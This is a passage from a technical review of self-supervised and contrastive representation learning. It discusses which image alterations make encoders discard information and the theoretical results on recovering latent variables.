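Wang and colleagues then added a task to VICReg. If training rotates an image by 30 degrees, for example, the network must also reconstruct the image at 10 and 20 degrees, which requires information about the rotation. With this task, the features explained more than 99% of the variation in angle and more than 90% in each of the other tested alterations. The method stayed competitive on tasks that require ignoring the alterations. The original pretext task had therefore caused the loss of rotation information, and a different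 task could prevent it.

Contrastive pretraining may also help less when classes differ only in fine details. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work* (Cole, 2022) found that it lagged far behind supervised training on fine-grained classes. The theory would explain this if such classes differ mainly in details that crops and colour changes remove, but the study did not isolate that cause and predates encoders such as DINOv3. According to Esser and colleagues, it is still an open question in general which alterations make a given loss learn a desired representation from given data.

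### Recovering the latent variables themselves

Another line of theory predicts that pretraining loses no information about the latent variables. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) assumes that an unknown function g turns a vector z of continuous latent variables into an input x = g(z), and that no two vectors give the same input. It also assumes that the vectors z are spread uniformly over a sphere, and that each positive pair comes from nearby vectors z and z̃, with probability proportional to $e^{\kappa z^{\top}\tilde z}$ for some constant κ. If f minimises the contrastive loss with unlimited negatives, and its output has the right dimension, then f(g(z)) is a rotation or reflection of z, up to scale. In simulations with ten latent variables, a linear map from the learned representation explained 99.4% of their variation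 when the assumptions held, and between 98% and 99.9% when they were violated in various ways. But recovery failed when the latent vectors were more concentrated than the positive pairs, because positive and negative pairs then look alike.

In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, Mikulasch and Zenke (2026) extended this result to models that predict the next representation in a sequence, with or without negatives. They proved that such a model recovers the latent variables up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) if the prediction errors are Gaussian, the encoder never maps two different inputs to the same point, and the predictions cover the whole latent space. In a simulation of a moving dot, a linear map from the learned representation explained 94% of the variation in the dot's true position.

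The two accounts differ mainly in what they assume about the views. In Zimmermann's model, the two views in a positive pair differ by a similar small amount in every latent variable, so all the variables are equally stable and an encoder with enough coordinates keeps them all. Colour changes violate this assumption when they scramble hair colour but leave the smile intact. Recovering every latent variable also doesn't guarantee that a task needs few labels. For example, a linear probe can predict a label that is a linear function of the latent variables, but not one that depends on whether two of them have the same sign.

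Mikulasch and Zenke also doubt that self-supervised encoders work by discarding irrelevant details. By common estimates, photographs vary in only a few tens of independent ways, while representations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so an encoder has room to keep nearly all of this variation. It can do so and still have a low B, because B measures only what a linear probe can use. The encoder that scatters images over the sphere gives every photograph its own point, which in principle preserves the photograph's class, but its B for the class is close to zero when the photographs far outnumber the coordinates.
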